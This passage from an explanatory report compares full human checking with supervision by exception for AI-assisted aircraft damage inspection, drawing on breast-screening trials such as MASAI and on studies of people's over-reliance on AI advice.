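If the inspector can find only one in ten of the defects that the tool leaves unmarked (c₁ = c₂ = 0.1), full checking finds an average of half a defect among the five, and exception checking breaks even with a gain of only 0.5 points. The two arrangements look almost equally good because neither finds much of the hidden damage. Reviewing more images would help little, so the airline would need a different method, such as ultrasound, or a later inspection when the crack has grown.

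Breast screening gives some idea of how much such misses overlap. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, software scored past scans from the Norwegian programme for risk from 1 to 10. It gave the top score to 92.7 per cent of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 40 per cent of 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

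The software therefore did much worse on the cancers that radiologists had not found. However, some of these may have been impossible for anyone to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the scans from 119 Swiss interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 69 per cent of them, even in hindsight.

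The overlap was also incomplete. The software gave its top score to 40 per cent of interval cancers but to only 9.1 per cent of the Norwegian scans with a negative result, which suggests that it could draw attention to some cancers that radiologists had overlooked. An airline cannot take its own value of c₁ from these figures, but it should not assume that a person and a tool fail independently.

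### A trial in which AI set the number of readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI's risk rating can safely determine how much human checking a scan gets. Two radiologists normally read each scan in European breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading.

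In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. If the software failed to process a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

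In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues say they showed radiologists the score to influence their readings. They expected fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones.

Scans with higher scores were much more likely to reveal cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a lower score. The 1.2 per cent of scans that the software flagged as extra high risk contained more than half of the cancers that screening found.

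Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the detection and workload figures for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

| Outcome | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
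| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports fewer interval cancers in that group, 82 against 93. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher, and the upper end of the interval was below that limit, so the result met their standard for being no worse.

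In MASAI, a human read every scan. The workload fell because most scans no longer got a second reading, so the trial did not test whether software can dismiss an image that nobody has seen. A routine aircraft inspection usually has only one inspector, so there is no second reading to drop. Critical maintenance tasks often have a second person, but the law requires an error-capturing method for those tasks. MASAI therefore supports adding a second inspector for high-scoring images more than it supports removing the only inspector.

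The radiologists also often overruled the software. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of women with extra-high-risk scans for tests, despite instructions to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false positive. An airline that wanted the same benefit would need inspectors who felt equally free to reject the software's marks. The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, worked at one centre and used one AI system, so even other hospitals might not get the same results.

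#### Scans that nobody reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial that compared two strategies for 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, the software dismissed low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists used AI to read the rest.

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it raised the share of women recalled for tests from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. Some of the extra detection presumably came from the AI support on the remaining scans, so the result does not show that leaving scans unread is itself beneficial.

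Because each scan went through both strategies, the researchers could check what the software had dismissed. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, compared with 54 for standard reading. ScreenPoint makes the software, and its figures imply a larger gain than the published detection rates do, so the comparison needs some caution. The company also says regulators have not cleared the software for use without a human reader.

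This is closer to supervision by exception than MASAI is. An airline could make the same comparison during a trial in which inspectors still examine every image.

### Ways to strengthen the checks

Both arrangements depend on how carefully people examine the images they open. Several measures could improve this, but few are supported by evidence from professionals, and published evidence from aircraft maintenance is even harder to find.

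#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They asked 199 members of the public to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one version, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

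When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation agreed with it 64 per cent of the time. With cognitive forcing, this fell to 48 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 8 to 27 per cent. However, participants without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than waiting.

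The measure also had drawbacks. Overall, participants chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably also led people to reject some correct suggestions. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. A 30-second wait on each of the 590 marked images in the illustrative example would add almost five hours to the job.

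Breast screening shows one way to keep human and AI judgements separate without asking anyone to revise an answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan went to joint review if the AI's score was above a set threshold, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading, though both radiologists still had to read every scan.

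With exception checking, the airline could use a quicker version of this by mixing the 590 marked images with the 470 or so from the random sample, hiding the marks, and having the inspector judge all 1,060 before seeing which ones the tool had marked. About one image in 11 would show damage, so the inspector would have reason to search each one. This would take longer than confirming marks, but far less time than examining 10,000 images.

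*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a related design for pathologists by Lindvall and colleagues. The software led pathologists to suspicious parts of a tissue image without showing how it had classified them. Its designers set the flagging threshold low enough that pathologists who found no tumour in those areas could be fairly sure the rest was also clear. Zhang's team also tested 32 professional pilots on choosing an alternative airport. Continuous information about nearby airports helped the pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they received both this information and recommendations.

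#### Written reasons for agreement

An airline could require inspectors to give a reason whenever they accept the software's result. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this, and later studies of other forcing measures give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for participants who did not enjoy demanding mental work.

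If an inspector takes 20 seconds to write a reason, writing one for each of 590 marked images takes more than three hours. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, an inspector might paste "within limits, no action" into every entry.

Asking the inspector to enter a measurement would probably be more useful than asking for a sentence, because another engineer can check a dent's recorded depth and the limit taken from the manual. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Software could make checking easier by showing the dent, its measured depth and the limit together.

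#### Planted test defects

A planted defect is an image of known damage that the airline adds to an inspector's ordinary work without identifying it. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert pictures of weapons into scans of real bags. The airline can use planted defects to measure c and d directly. They also make images of damage more common, which should help because people miss more when they seldom find anything.

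Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short training periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a suitable standard for reporting targets when targets later became rare. This training would need to be tested separately with aircraft inspectors.

A useful measurement also requires many planted images. If inspectors find 12 of 30 planted cracks, the true rate is plausibly between about 25 and 58 per cent. If they find 120 of 300, the range narrows to about 35 to 46 per cent. To measure c, the airline must use cracks that the tool leaves unmarked, and collecting 300 of those could take years.

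Planting test images also creates a new hazard, because one left in the aircraft's record could ground a sound aircraft or send engineers looking for a crack that does not exist. The software would therefore have to identify and remove every planted image before the inspector signs off the task.

#### Random audit

The 5 per cent sample in the illustrative comparison is a random audit of the images the tool left unmarked. For each batch of 10,000 images, it requires about 470 extra reviews and finds 0.15 missed defects on average. It would also be slow to show that the tool was getting worse, since it would find no missed defects in most batches.

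Auditing the marks that the inspector rejected would protect the aircraft better than auditing unmarked images. Suppose the inspector correctly rejects all 495 false marks but also rejects 9.5 of the 95 correct ones. About one in 53 rejected marks would then show real damage, compared with about one in 1,900 unmarked images. A second inspector who reviewed all of the roughly 505 rejected marks and recognised half the real damage would recover nearly five defects.

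These benefits are calculated from the example, and the actual benefits depend on whether two inspectors make the same mistake. In 2015, an inspector attributed the fan-blade indication to a paint flaw, and a second inspector with the same training might have agreed with him. The auditor should at least judge the image before learning that a colleague rejected the mark.

#### Stated uncertainty

Software can display a confidence level for each result, which helps an inspector decide where to spend time. Zhang and colleagues report that, in several experiments, stated confidence improved people's decisions about when to rely on AI. But the figures have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the marks with a stated confidence of 80 per cent should turn out to be real damage. Models' confidence figures are often poorly calibrated.

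In the meal experiment, a version that displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not perform significantly differently from one that gave only an explanation. A confidence score on every image also gives inspectors more to read. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because they found it too demanding to reconcile with their own judgement.

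The software could instead give no answer when its confidence is low. The same paper argues that this should reduce the burden on people who consider themselves experts. Less confident users may find it less helpful, because they rely on the advice for unfamiliar problems. In a hangar, the software would have to label any image it gave no answer for as "not assessed", so that nobody assumes the part is sound.

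#### Rotation

Rotation can mean moving people between tasks or periodically giving the software's task back to a person. The second has some experimental support. In a 1996 flight simulation study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than participants who had left it running throughout.

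The effect might not last through a night shift, and a crack in an image is less obvious than a faulty gauge. An inspector who handles one batch in ten without the tool also loses the time it would have saved on that batch. Moving people between tasks takes less labour, but an incoming inspector may not know what a driver or colleague told the previous one about the aircraft.

### Where critical tasks could set the boundary

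Airlines already identify critical maintenance tasks, so they could use that list to decide where supervision by exception is unacceptable. For the rudder actuator, an engineer would check all the work, and the independent inspector would then examine it without seeing the AI's assessment. If both relied on the same output, one software error could mislead them.

The European definition, however, covers only tasks that assemble or disturb part of the aircraft, so it leaves out inspections that disturb nothing, such as photographing a fuselage. Missing a crack in the fuselage could be as dangerous as misassembling a control. The boundary therefore also needs to include inspections for damage that could threaten safety. The MSG-3 analysis already identifies the failures that could do so.

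One possible allocation, which no regulator has adopted, would be:

| Work | What people check | How the tool helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical maintenance task | All the work, followed by an independent inspection | Adds a check after both people have judged |
| Inspection for damage that could threaten safety | Every image or area, before the marks appear | Sends high-scoring images to a second inspector |
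| Recurring inspection for minor, slow-growing damage | Marked images, rejected marks and a random sample | Selects images, once the airline has measured how much it misses |
| Monitoring of parts whose failure does not affect safety | Alerts, and any loss of data | Replaces or schedules the routine check |

The airline should choose the row by the consequence of failure, but it may use the lighter checks in the last two rows only if evidence about the tool supports them. In the illustrative comparison, if the airline has measured that exception checking raises d by 5 percentage points, and the values of c stay the same, the tool must mark at least about 88 of every 100 images showing damage to break even. A test in which it marks 95 of 100 would barely establish this, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 89 per cent.

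When an airline changes the camera, software version or aircraft type, it should return to full checking until it has repeated the test. It therefore needs to keep enough trained inspectors to do full checking.

### When the risk rating is wrong

If the tool's own risk rating determines how much checking an image gets, an image with damage that the software fails to recognise will probably be rated low risk and so lose the human check that could have corrected the error. In MASAI, a cancer with a low score was unmarked and got one reader instead of two, and that reader knew the software had rated cancer as unlikely.

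In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45 per cent of interval cancers had a score of 10. The other 55 per cent would have had a single reader under the MASAI rules, although a second reader could not have found those that were invisible on the scan. In the first part of the trial, radiologists also found six cancers among the 30,464 lowest-risk scans, which screening would have missed if nobody had read low-scoring scans.

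An airline can limit this danger by rating the harm a missed defect would cause separately from the software's score for each image. Engineers can rate the harm before the inspection, and their rating sets the minimum amount of human checking. The airline can then use the software's score to add a second inspector, but not to reduce checking below that minimum. A wrong low score does less harm under this rule, but the airline also saves less labour, because inspectors still have to examine thousands of images the software scored as low-risk wherever the minimum is a full check.

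The engineers' rating can be wrong too, for instance if they overlook how two minor failures could combine. People may also relax the minimum in practice after years of good results. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time.

They also planned to keep the trial's scans so that researchers could test new versions of the software against the known outcomes. An airline could build a similar library from images of parts that engineers later took apart. It would need to include parts the software had rated as low risk, since a library made up only of parts that someone already suspected would reveal few of the software's wrong low ratings.
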